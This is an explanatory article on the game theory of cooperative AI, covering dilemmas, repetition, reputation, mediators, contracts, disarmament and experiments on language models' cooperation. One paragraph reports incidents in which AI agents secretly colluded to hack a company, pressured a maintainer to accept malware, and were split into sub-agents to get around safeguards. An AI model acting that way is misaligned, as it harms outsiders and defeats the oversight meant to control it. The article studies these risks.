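# Foundations of Cooperative AI: the game theory and decision theory of strategic AI agents

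## What is this research about, and what must a reader know first?

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research about agents that could do better together but often fail to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name and defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. An agent here is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as a driving system or a language model that buys services for its user. Even if each agent in a group does roughly what its owner wants, the group may reach a result that no owner would have chosen. Theoretical work in the field studies why this happens and which parts of existing theory need reworking, since that theory was developed for people, and programs differ from people in ways that matter for strategy.

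*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) begins with the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index dropped by about 9% in a very short time. High-frequency traders, who trade by algorithm, played a major role. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect similar accidents to spread to areas such as autonomous vehicles and the electrical grid as AI takes over more of the world. In a talk with the same title, Conitzer (2023) called these accidents "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

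The main tool for studying such tragedies is game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that the theoretical foundations of cooperative AI fit most naturally in game theory, though they accept that one can also study how humans cooperate or run experiments. Decision theory, which concerns how a single agent should choose under uncertainty, is needed where game theory's usual assumptions about choice don't hold.

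### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
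| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a *dominated action*, meaning that the same player has another action that is better whatever the others do. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1.

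A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, and it may involve a coin toss. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Going from 1 each to 3 each would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one player better off and none worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

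Suppose the column player wanted only to hurt the row player. It would defect, and the row player could still get 1 by defecting too. This is the row player's *minimax value*, the payoff a player can still get when all the others try to hold it down. Game theorists call payoffs individually rational if they give every player at least its minimax value. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but the outcome in which one player gets 4 and the other 0 does not, because the second player could secure 1 by defecting. The folk theorems are results stating that, in a given setting, every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium.

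The Prisoner's Dilemma can arise even between unselfish players, because a payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and Fund 2 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 2 equally highly. If both clean streets, each gets a payoff of 30,000 units, assuming that neither values clean streets in the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also values the other's donation. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does, so both clean streets, although both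 would prefer that they had both given to the climate.

### Why aligning each agent may not be enough

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that the problem can remain even when developers align AI systems well, that is, give each system the goals people want it to have. They illustrate this with a second game, the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994.

In their version, two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality *q* is the lower of the two levels. Humanity cares about *q* but is not a player. The agents also care about *q*, but their goals differ slightly from humanity's because the agent that chooses the lower level gets a bonus of 4. If they tie, each gets 2.

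Start with both agents at 7. Each gets 7 plus 2, or 9. If one of them drops to 6, overall quality falls to 6, but that agent now collects the whole bonus and gets 10. The other is left with 6 and has every reason to come down as well. The same temptation then repeats at each level:

| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level gets | The other is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
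| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | no lower level exists | |

When both agents choose level 0, each gets 2, and an agent that raised its level alone would get 0. So the pair 0,0 is an equilibrium in which the service is worthless.

No equilibrium exists above level 0, even if the agents randomise. Suppose that the highest level the other agent might choose is *k*, and *k* is above 0. Then choosing *k* − 1 is better than choosing *k*, because it earns one point more if the other plays *k*, two points more if the other plays *k* − 1, and the same if the other plays anything lower. Levels above *k* do worse still. So in any equilibrium above level 0, each agent's highest level would have to be below the other's, which is impossible.

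The outcome is also as bad for each agent as if the other were trying to harm it, even though the two nearly share a goal. An agent that chooses 0 gets at least 2 whatever the other does, and a hostile opponent could hold it to exactly 2, which is its minimax value.

Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning individual agents is not enough to align the system they make up. They add that typical learning algorithms would converge to the same bad equilibrium if they used only the learning agent's own payoff. How convincing the example is depends on what "nearly aligned" means, since a bonus of 4 looks large when quality runs only from 0 to 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld correctly point out that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. With levels from 0 to 700, the bonus is less than 1% of the range, and the agents still end up at 0.

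The slide depends on the size of the bonus relative to a single step in quality. An agent that undercuts a tie by one level loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so undercutting benefits the agent only if the bonus exceeds 2. With a bonus of 1, both agents could stay at 7 and neither would gain by moving. Better alignment therefore helps when quality comes in coarse steps, but if agents can lower quality by arbitrarily small amounts, even slight misalignment is enough to cause the slide.

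Even perfectly aligned agents can fail to coordinate. If the bonus is removed altogether, both agents want exactly what humanity wants, and both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. But both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because the service is only as good as its weaker part, so an agent that raises its level alone doesn't improve it. The agents would still need some way to settle on the good equilibrium.

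Conitzer and Oesterheld also suggest a reading of the game in which neither agent is misaligned. Each agent is perfectly faithful to a different group of people, and the two groups' aims conflict slightly. This is probably the more realistic case, because different customers will employ different agents, and a developer cannot remove a conflict between customers by making each agent more loyal.

Current language models seem to fall into such traps when the games are simple. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026), Tewolde describes experiments in which six models played such games with one another. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means the cooperative outcome, the models averaged 0.072 in one-shot play, and recent models defected consistently whether or not they reasoned before answering. Tewolde also cites a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models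 optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. These results are evidence against the hope that smarter models will come to cooperate unaided, but the games are stylised, with explicit payoffs, and don't show how often agents face such incentives in real work.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) discusses three cases that have worried safety researchers in the past year. In the first, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In the second, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In the third, a hacking group split a campaign among sub-agents to get around safeguards. Anderson concludes that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to the group. This agrees with Conitzer and Oesterheld's conclusion, but the mechanism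 is nearly the opposite of theirs, because in the first two cases the agents cooperated with each other at the expense of outsiders. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that cooperation is sometimes unwelcome, as when rival firms' pricing algorithms collude against customers.

### What changes when the players are software

People often face dilemmas like those in both games, and they have remedies, such as dealing with the same partner again. AI adds options that people lack. In *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, a Future of Life Institute profile in his own words, Conitzer says that designers can make AI agents "fundamentally unlike strategic human agents" but often overlook this because they take the human condition as their model. He adds that with such agents, researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even forming beliefs start to fall short.

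Five properties of software do most of the work.

- Anyone who has an agent's files can copy it, and different people may well send copies of the same agent to act for them. Should an agent that meets its own copy treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will do, as evidential decision theorists hold, or ignore the correlation because it causes nothing, as causal decision theorists hold?
- Agents can read each other's source code if their owners publish it, as the two charitable funds might do because donors demand transparency. Can programs cooperate on the strength of what they read, when each is trying to predict a program that is trying to predict it?
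- One agent can run another agent's program to see what it would do. How should an agent act when it can't tell whether it is making a real decision or taking part in someone's simulation?
- Operators can erase an agent's memory, for privacy or for testing, and then put it in the same situation again. What should such an agent believe about how many times it has already been there?
- Programmers can add lines of code that rule out certain strategies, and let the other side check that they have done so. In what order can two parties give up options like this, if neither is willing to be the first to disarm completely?

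Some of these properties have human counterparts. For example, states inspect each other's arsenals, and people forget things. But software is unusual in how easily and exactly these operations can be done. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a market regulator using a method it could not use on human traders. The regulator wants to stop a harmful trading strategy that it cannot easily detect on the real exchange, so it puts copies of the trading agents on a simulated exchange, watches what they do there, and fines them in real dollars if they use the strategy. An agent that cannot tell the two exchanges apart may conclude that the strategy isn't worth the risk.

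Research on the foundations of cooperative AI relies mainly on *noncooperative* game theory, in which every player chooses separately and an agreement lasts only if the players have reason to keep it. Despite the field's name, this is different from *cooperative game theory*, an older subject that studies how coalitions form and act. Cooperative game theory assumes that some mechanism lets a coalition enforce its agreements. Under that assumption the Prisoner's Dilemma is hardly a dilemma, because the players would sign a binding agreement to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld allow that cooperative game theory may still play some part in the field later.

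### The field and its laboratory

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. Much of the earlier work on groups of AI agents had assumed that all the agents want the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more attention to mixed motives, where agents' interests only partly overlap and trust becomes a problem. They sorted the skills needed for cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. As an example of commitment, a car in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes, and the driver in the next lane would let it in if it could credibly promise to keep crossing and not stay in that lane. They also warned that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce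 others.

They described themselves as immersed in deep learning, and much of what they asked for was training environments where agents could learn to cooperate. The more theoretical programme soon got its own institution. In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* that Vincent Conitzer, then a professor at Duke University, would come to Pittsburgh to lead a new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, or FOCAL. The Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel, since renamed Polaris Ventures, gave $3 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a London-based funder, gave $500,000, its first major grant. In its *Announcements*, the foundation describes the lab's goal as creating foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation.

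Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper, published at the AI conference AAAI, is the lab's research agenda. It runs roughly from remedies that make sense for humans to ones that would sound far-fetched for them. It starts with repeated games, disarmament, cooperation between copies and between programs that read each other's code, and the beliefs of agents that may be copies or simulations. The last topic is equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium the players will or should play when there are several. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard this problem as cutting across all the others. They wrote that many of the individual lines of research already existed but that the agenda as a whole had received little study.

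The lab still exists in late 2026, though its focus has shifted somewhat. Conitzer's Carnegie Mellon University staff profile, *Vincent Conitzer*, lists him as its director. In his recent slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he presents himself under both FOCAL and a newer Carnegie Mellon centre, CoRe Safe AI, which receives money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The centre's home page, *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*, describes a wider aim of thinking conceptually about AI safety in light of today's systems, but not only about those systems. The slides accordingly cover shutdown mechanisms and the alignment of language models as well as strategic interaction. Oesterheld, formerly the lab's assistant director, has finished his doctorate and works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. He remains active in the subject,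 and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) records his talk on equilibrium selection. Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who works with Conitzer, extends the programme to experiments on language models.

Much of the work has always been done elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants list, last updated in December 2024, includes Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford, where researchers study agents that take account of, and even influence, how other agents learn. Joseph Halpern at Cornell is trying to define what it means for agents to share an intention. Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty at Michigan are working on how to measure cooperativeness. In 2023, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT ran a contest on whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

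When Carnegie Mellon announced FOCAL, Conitzer said that there were not yet many situations in which independent AI systems interact, and that the worry was about the future. By June 2026, funders said such situations were beginning to emerge. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes ecosystems of agents that different parties deploy on shared digital infrastructure, and calls a focus on the safety and alignment of individual models insufficient. It accompanies a joint call for research proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the available funding as up to $10 million, nearly three times FOCAL's founding funding.

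## Which arrangements make cooperation pay for selfish agents?

Two selfish players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because nothing that happens afterwards depends on what they do. People have long addressed this by changing the situation without making the players less selfish. They deal with the same partner again, ask about a stranger's record, hand the decision to a go-between, sign a contract, or disarm in stages. Software agents can do all of these too.

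### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player values a point in the next round at γ points now, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there is a next round.

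Let both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and defect forever after the first defection. A player who keeps to it gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to the strategy is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ must be at least 1/3. A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so the loss outweighs the gain even if the player cares only moderately about the future.

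The punishment is also credible. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and defecting is the best reply to that. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game, including points reached only if someone deviates. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that tit for tat, made famous by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, fails this test. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If the column player defects once, tit for tat requires the row player to retaliate just as the column player returns to cooperation, and from then on the two take turns exploiting each other. The row player gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. By ignoring the defection it would get 3 every time, which is worth more whenever γ is above 1/3, so its threat to retaliate is not credible.

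The players must not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The folk theorem for repeated games extends the result beyond grim trigger. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax value, which is 1 here. One such combination is 3 each. Another is 3.5 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player, which results when the column player always cooperates and the row player defects in every second round. The column player accepts this because both would defect forever if it refused. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not single it out, and the players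 still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

Conitzer and Oesterheld list other limits. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Players must also be more patient when they gain less from cooperating. If mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points instead of 3, a defector would gain 2 points now and lose only 1 point in each later round, so the required discount factor would rise from 1/3 to 2/3.

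### When partners change

An agent that deals with thousands of strangers can cheat one and move on to the next. Reputation can deter this if later partners can look up what the agent did before. If every later partner sees a defection and refuses to cooperate from then on, the agent faces the same payoffs as under grim trigger, so the threshold is again 1/3.

An agent's record of past moves can be hard to interpret. Suppose agent A defects against agent B. Agent C meets A next, sees the defection on A's record, and defects in return. When agent D then meets C, it finds a defection on C's record too. If D sees only C's own moves, it cannot tell whether C exploited an innocent partner or punished a guilty one, so it may mistake C for a cheat.

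*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this in theory with a rule called the standing norm. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only if it fails to cooperate with partners who were all good at the time. Good agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, so C stays good after punishing A. To apply the rule, D has to know about C's partners, their partners, and so on back to the beginning. The paper also proves that cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium when agents see only their partner's own history, but in that case the threats that support it need not be credible.

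Other agents may also be slow to learn of a defection. In the running game, suppose a defector collects 4 points per round for *d* rounds before anyone punishes it. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if γ^*d* is at least 1/3. If punishment starts after two rounds instead of one, the minimum γ rises from 0.33 to 0.58. If it starts after five, the minimum is 0.80.

On a social network, the delay depends on who talks to whom. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) gives the example of neighbourhood shops that serve different but overlapping sets of customers. *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) studies players who see how their partners treat them but not how those partners treat anyone else. It measures how slowly information spreads through a network, calls this the network's viscosity, and proves that viscosity is lowest in cliques, where everyone is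 linked to everyone else.

Moon and Conitzer (2015), in *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, study which agents can keep cooperating when news spreads from neighbour to neighbour. They prove that each network has a single largest set of agents who can cooperate forever in equilibrium, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. Running the algorithm on random networks, they found what looks like a phase transition, in which the cooperating set jumped from everyone to no one as the value of cooperation or the discount factor changed gradually.

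A chain reaction probably explains the jump. An agent cooperates because its neighbours would punish defection, which they can do only by withdrawing their own cooperation. When one agent stops cooperating, its neighbours have less to lose by defecting, so some of them defect too. A high rate of cooperation today may therefore give designers of agent networks little warning that a small change in conditions would end it. For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition a rather brittle solution.

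### Delegating the choice, or paying for it

Some arrangements work even if the players meet only once. A *mediator* is a third party that publishes in advance how it will act for anyone who delegates to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate.

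| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating to the mediator does as well as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and better if the other player delegates. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting, and if both players delegate, they get 3 each. Using the mediator is voluntary, and it needs no power to punish, but the players must trust it to follow its published plan. Navigation apps are a loose parallel, since a central system can coordinate drivers who let the app choose their route.

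A *contract* changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays 2 points to the other. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 4 − 2 = 2 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 0 + 2 = 2 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting, since the two payments cancel out when both defect. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. Both players want to sign because they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

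Contracts can also reach results that the original game rules out. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can either take 1 point or do something that earns it nothing but gives player 2 10 points. If player 2 promises to pay 5 points for the second action, both end up with 5, whereas player 1 could get at most 1 in the original game.

As Tewolde and colleagues note, economists showed in 2005 that payments that players promise unilaterally do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore require everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect, or let the players build up payments in small steps. Payment schemes also rely on a point being worth roughly as much to the receiver as to the giver, which fails if, for instance, the giver is emotionally attached to what it hands over.

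Defecting remains the better choice even if the players can talk beforehand without binding themselves, one player can commit to a strategy first, or an outsider can recommend actions to both.

### Disarmament

Players can also make cooperation possible by giving up options. At first this looks foolish, since an extra option rarely hurts the player who has it. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, show why selfish players may do it anyway. They add a third action, Painful, to the running game and leave its other payoffs as they were:

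| A player chooses Painful and the other chooses | The player who chose Painful gets | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Painful | 0 | 0 |

Defect is still best whatever the other player does, so both players get 1 without disarmament. In the disarmament stage, the players take turns permanently removing actions, and each sees what the other removes. When a player declines to remove anything, both play the game that remains.

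The row player removes Defect first. If the column player stopped here, it would defect, the row player would answer with Painful, and each would get 0.5. The column player does better by removing its own Defect. Cooperating is then the best remaining action for both, and each gets 3. The row player is willing to go first because it foresees this.

The scheme works because Painful, although nobody ever plays it, leaves the row player with a way to hurt a partner that doesn't disarm in turn. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a row player that gave up Defect could only cooperate, so the column player would stop disarming at once and get a payoff of 4. Under Deng and Conitzer's exact test, a disarmament schedule can be part of a Nash equilibrium if, at every step, the player whose turn it is could not guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end of the schedule.

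Checking a proposed schedule against this test is easy, but finding out whether any schedule works is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every large game. Deng and Conitzer prove this by starting from a classic puzzle: given a network of points joined by lines, can you choose half of the points so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end? They then build a game in which the row player owns one weapon for each point and must decide how many to discard first. It has to keep a weapon for at least one end of every line, because otherwise the column player could safely use an action that belongs to the uncovered line. But it can keep no more than half of its weapons, because with more it would gain by stopping and attacking once the column player had disarmed. A successful three-step schedule therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem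 stays hard when the number of steps is unlimited.

This is a worst-case result, so small or well-structured games may still be easy. But it means two agents cannot count on finding a route to disarmament, even if one exists.

Cooperation is easier to reach if players can give up part of an action. Suppose each player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma can cap the probability with which it may defect. If the row player defects with probability *p* and the column player with probability *q*, the row player's expected payoff is 3 + *p* − 3*q*. A player loses 0.1 by lowering its own cap by 0.1, and gains 0.3 when the other does the same. The two can therefore take turns lowering their caps, in steps small enough that neither ever risks a large loss.

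A known final step would undo this, just as a known final round undoes cooperation in a repeated game, because the player who takes the last step gets nothing in return. Deng and Conitzer therefore give disarmament a small chance of ending after every step. If that chance is 10%, for example, both players are willing to halve their caps at each turn. As the chance approaches zero, each player's expected payoff approaches 3.

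Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for this kind of disarmament. For any feasible payoffs above both players' minimax values, some equilibrium gives each player at least that much, even though they play the underlying game only once. Reaching such payoffs exactly may take infinitely many steps, but a moderate number gets close. The process does not always end in full cooperation. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 12 instead of 4, both players could reduce their probability of defecting to one half, which would give each an average of 4, more than they would get by always cooperating.

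Deng and Conitzer suggest that a player can commit to a probability by tying an action to something random, such as the weather. If three days in ten are cloudy, a player that makes itself unable to defect on cloudy days will defect with a probability of at most 70%. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the idea suits AI better than people, since a program's own code can enforce such a cap.

Real disarmament usually removes a resource, such as a weapon, along with every plan that uses it. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) studies this case. In its example, each side has a weapon that gives its user 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. If both use it, each ends up with −1. Neither side will scrap its only weapon outright, because the other would then keep its own. But if they take turns scrapping half of what they have left, neither gains by stopping, and both payoffs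 approach 0. The paper extends the folk theorem to any number of players, provided they can scrap fractions of their resources. Disarmament cannot make a player use a resource that harms its owner.

They left two practical problems for later work. A player may not see clearly what the other has removed, and the other may later restore it. Both problems matter for software, because an operator can keep a backup of the code it deletes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses the same kind of commitment to achieve safe Pareto improvements, and reports that finding suitable commitments is NP-complete there too.

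### How language models play when left alone

All these results concern ideal players. Language models, trained on human text, might cooperate without any arrangement or fail to use a good one. Studies of how they play social dilemmas have produced surprisingly different findings.

Many studies find that models cooperate more than people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five open models, most of them small and a generation or more old, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. An overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except for GPT-4, which never forgave a single defection. In *Evolutionary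 Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote whole strategies for the repeated game, which the researchers turned into programs. Four models from three companies leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Tewolde and colleagues found nearly the opposite in one-shot games, where recent models almost always defected. Differences in setup explain part of the conflict. In a repeated game with one partner, cooperating can be the selfish choice, so a cooperative strategy there is not evidence of kindness. Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximise its own points. The older models' behaviour with changing partners is harder to explain by self-interest and may reflect weaker strategic reasoning. GPT-4o, the only old model in *CoopEval*, fits this explanation, since it cooperated about half the time in three of the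 four games even though defecting earned more points.

Even the number of past rounds a model remembers can matter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *The Memory Curse* that longer histories tend to erode cooperation, though the effect varies a great deal by model and game. Two Llama models that answered without reasoning cooperated in nearly every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether they saw no history or 80 rounds of it. Together, these studies give little support to any general claim about how cooperative language models are.

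### CoopEval: the arrangements compared

*CoopEval* is the first study to compare several of these arrangements on the same agents. It covers repetition, two forms of reputation, mediation and contracts, but not disarmament, which Tewolde and colleagues call a natural extension.

They first prove that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, mediation or contracts let the players reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with full records, if the game is likely enough to continue. The proofs all take the form of grim trigger, where everyone plays their part in the better outcome unless someone deviates, after which everyone reverts to the worse equilibrium. Universal defection, with every contract rejected, also remains an equilibrium under all of the arrangements,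 so the theorem shows that cooperation is stable once it exists, but not that agents will find it.

Tewolde and colleagues ran their experiments on four social dilemmas. The first two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a short Traveler's Dilemma with four levels. The third was a Public Goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot that grows by half before all three share it equally. The fourth was a Trust Game, in which one player decides how much to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

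The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models met three times in each game. Reputation requires partners to vary, so under that arrangement each model instead got a new random partner every round. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of more than 50,000. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels so that models could not just recite the textbook answer.

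Under repetition and reputation, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and they saw what had happened in the past three rounds. By the grim-trigger calculation, 80% is enough to sustain cooperation in all of these games, as the minimum ranges from 25% for the Traveler's Dilemma to 62.5% for the Trust Game. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract. The models then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and played the game under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every model signed it.

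The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates fully). The last column, explained below, shows what happened after the more successful models had spread.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
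| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' partners too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because the other arrangements worked poorly in the Public Goods game, which had three players. Repetition worked best in the Trust Game but achieved little in two of the other games. Reputation hardly helped in the Traveler's Dilemma.

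Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition between the six models using *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary biology. Each model started with an equal share of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times its payoff against the current population, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. Models that earned more gained share relative to those that earned less, as if users kept switching to whichever agent did better. If one model kept earning a point more per game than another, its share relative to the other's would grow by about 10% per step.

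Without any arrangement, selection made outcomes slightly worse because it drove out GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection drove out the models that cooperated badly, and the rest reached nearly full cooperation. In the Public Goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen did very well in the mixed population but fell near the bottom once selection had changed the population. It had probably profited from weaker deals that the other models accepted, since its average payoff was higher than universal cooperation would give.

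Tewolde and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrangements are robust against strong models. It is good evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on naive players. But the selection only reshuffled six fixed models, using payoffs from games they had already played, so no model learned anything and no new strategy could appear. The result doesn't show whether cooperation would survive agents trained to exploit these arrangements, and Tewolde and colleagues leave testing such agents to future work.

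### Why equal theory gave unequal results

The arrangements are nearly equivalent under the theorem but performed very differently, most plausibly because they require different things of the players. Under a good contract, a model only has to read the new payoffs and recognize that cooperating gives it a higher payoff whatever the others do. Under repetition it has to predict how its partner will react, and under reputation it has to predict how strangers will react.

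The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. Self-interest and equilibrium play were the most common reasons under every arrangement, so the models cooperated mostly because they judged it to be in their interest. But under reputation, 58% of the explanations also mentioned uncertainty about what the other players would do, a much higher share than under the other arrangements.

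Voting also helped contracts and mediation, because it turned a single good proposal into the rule for everyone. At least one proposal won every player's approval in usually 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the game. Under repetition and reputation, the models had no comparable way to settle on one of the many equilibria. The comparison therefore measures contracts and mediators together with a method of agreeing on them, and repetition might have scored higher if the players could first have voted on a shared strategy.

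The gap between contracts and mediation came largely from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". After selection reduced the weak models' share, mediation did as well as contracts.

Reputation also failed to encourage cooperation. In the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record. The records then filled with defections, and the models answered a partner's defection by defecting 80% to 100% of the time. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A reputation system needs the opposite, because an agent gains little from a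 good reputation if others don't treat it better for having one.

Models did worse when they also saw the histories of their partners' partners than when they saw only their partners' own, even though the theorem's proof for reputation relies on the fuller record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% cut the average score from 0.54 to 0.32, although in theory a longer future should encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found, but it does not explain why a longer future would lower scores.

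A further test suggests that the added complexity of contracts can lower payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, so the players only need to trust each other to do it. The order of the arrangements was reversed in this game. Both forms of reputation came within about 2% of the maximum payoff of 5, repetition averaged 4.8, mediation 4.7, and contracts came last at 4.3. GPT-4o and Qwen again had trouble. Before choosing a remedy, a designer would therefore want to know whether the agents are tempted to defect or merely need to coordinate, because payments help with the first problem but can get in the way of solving the second.

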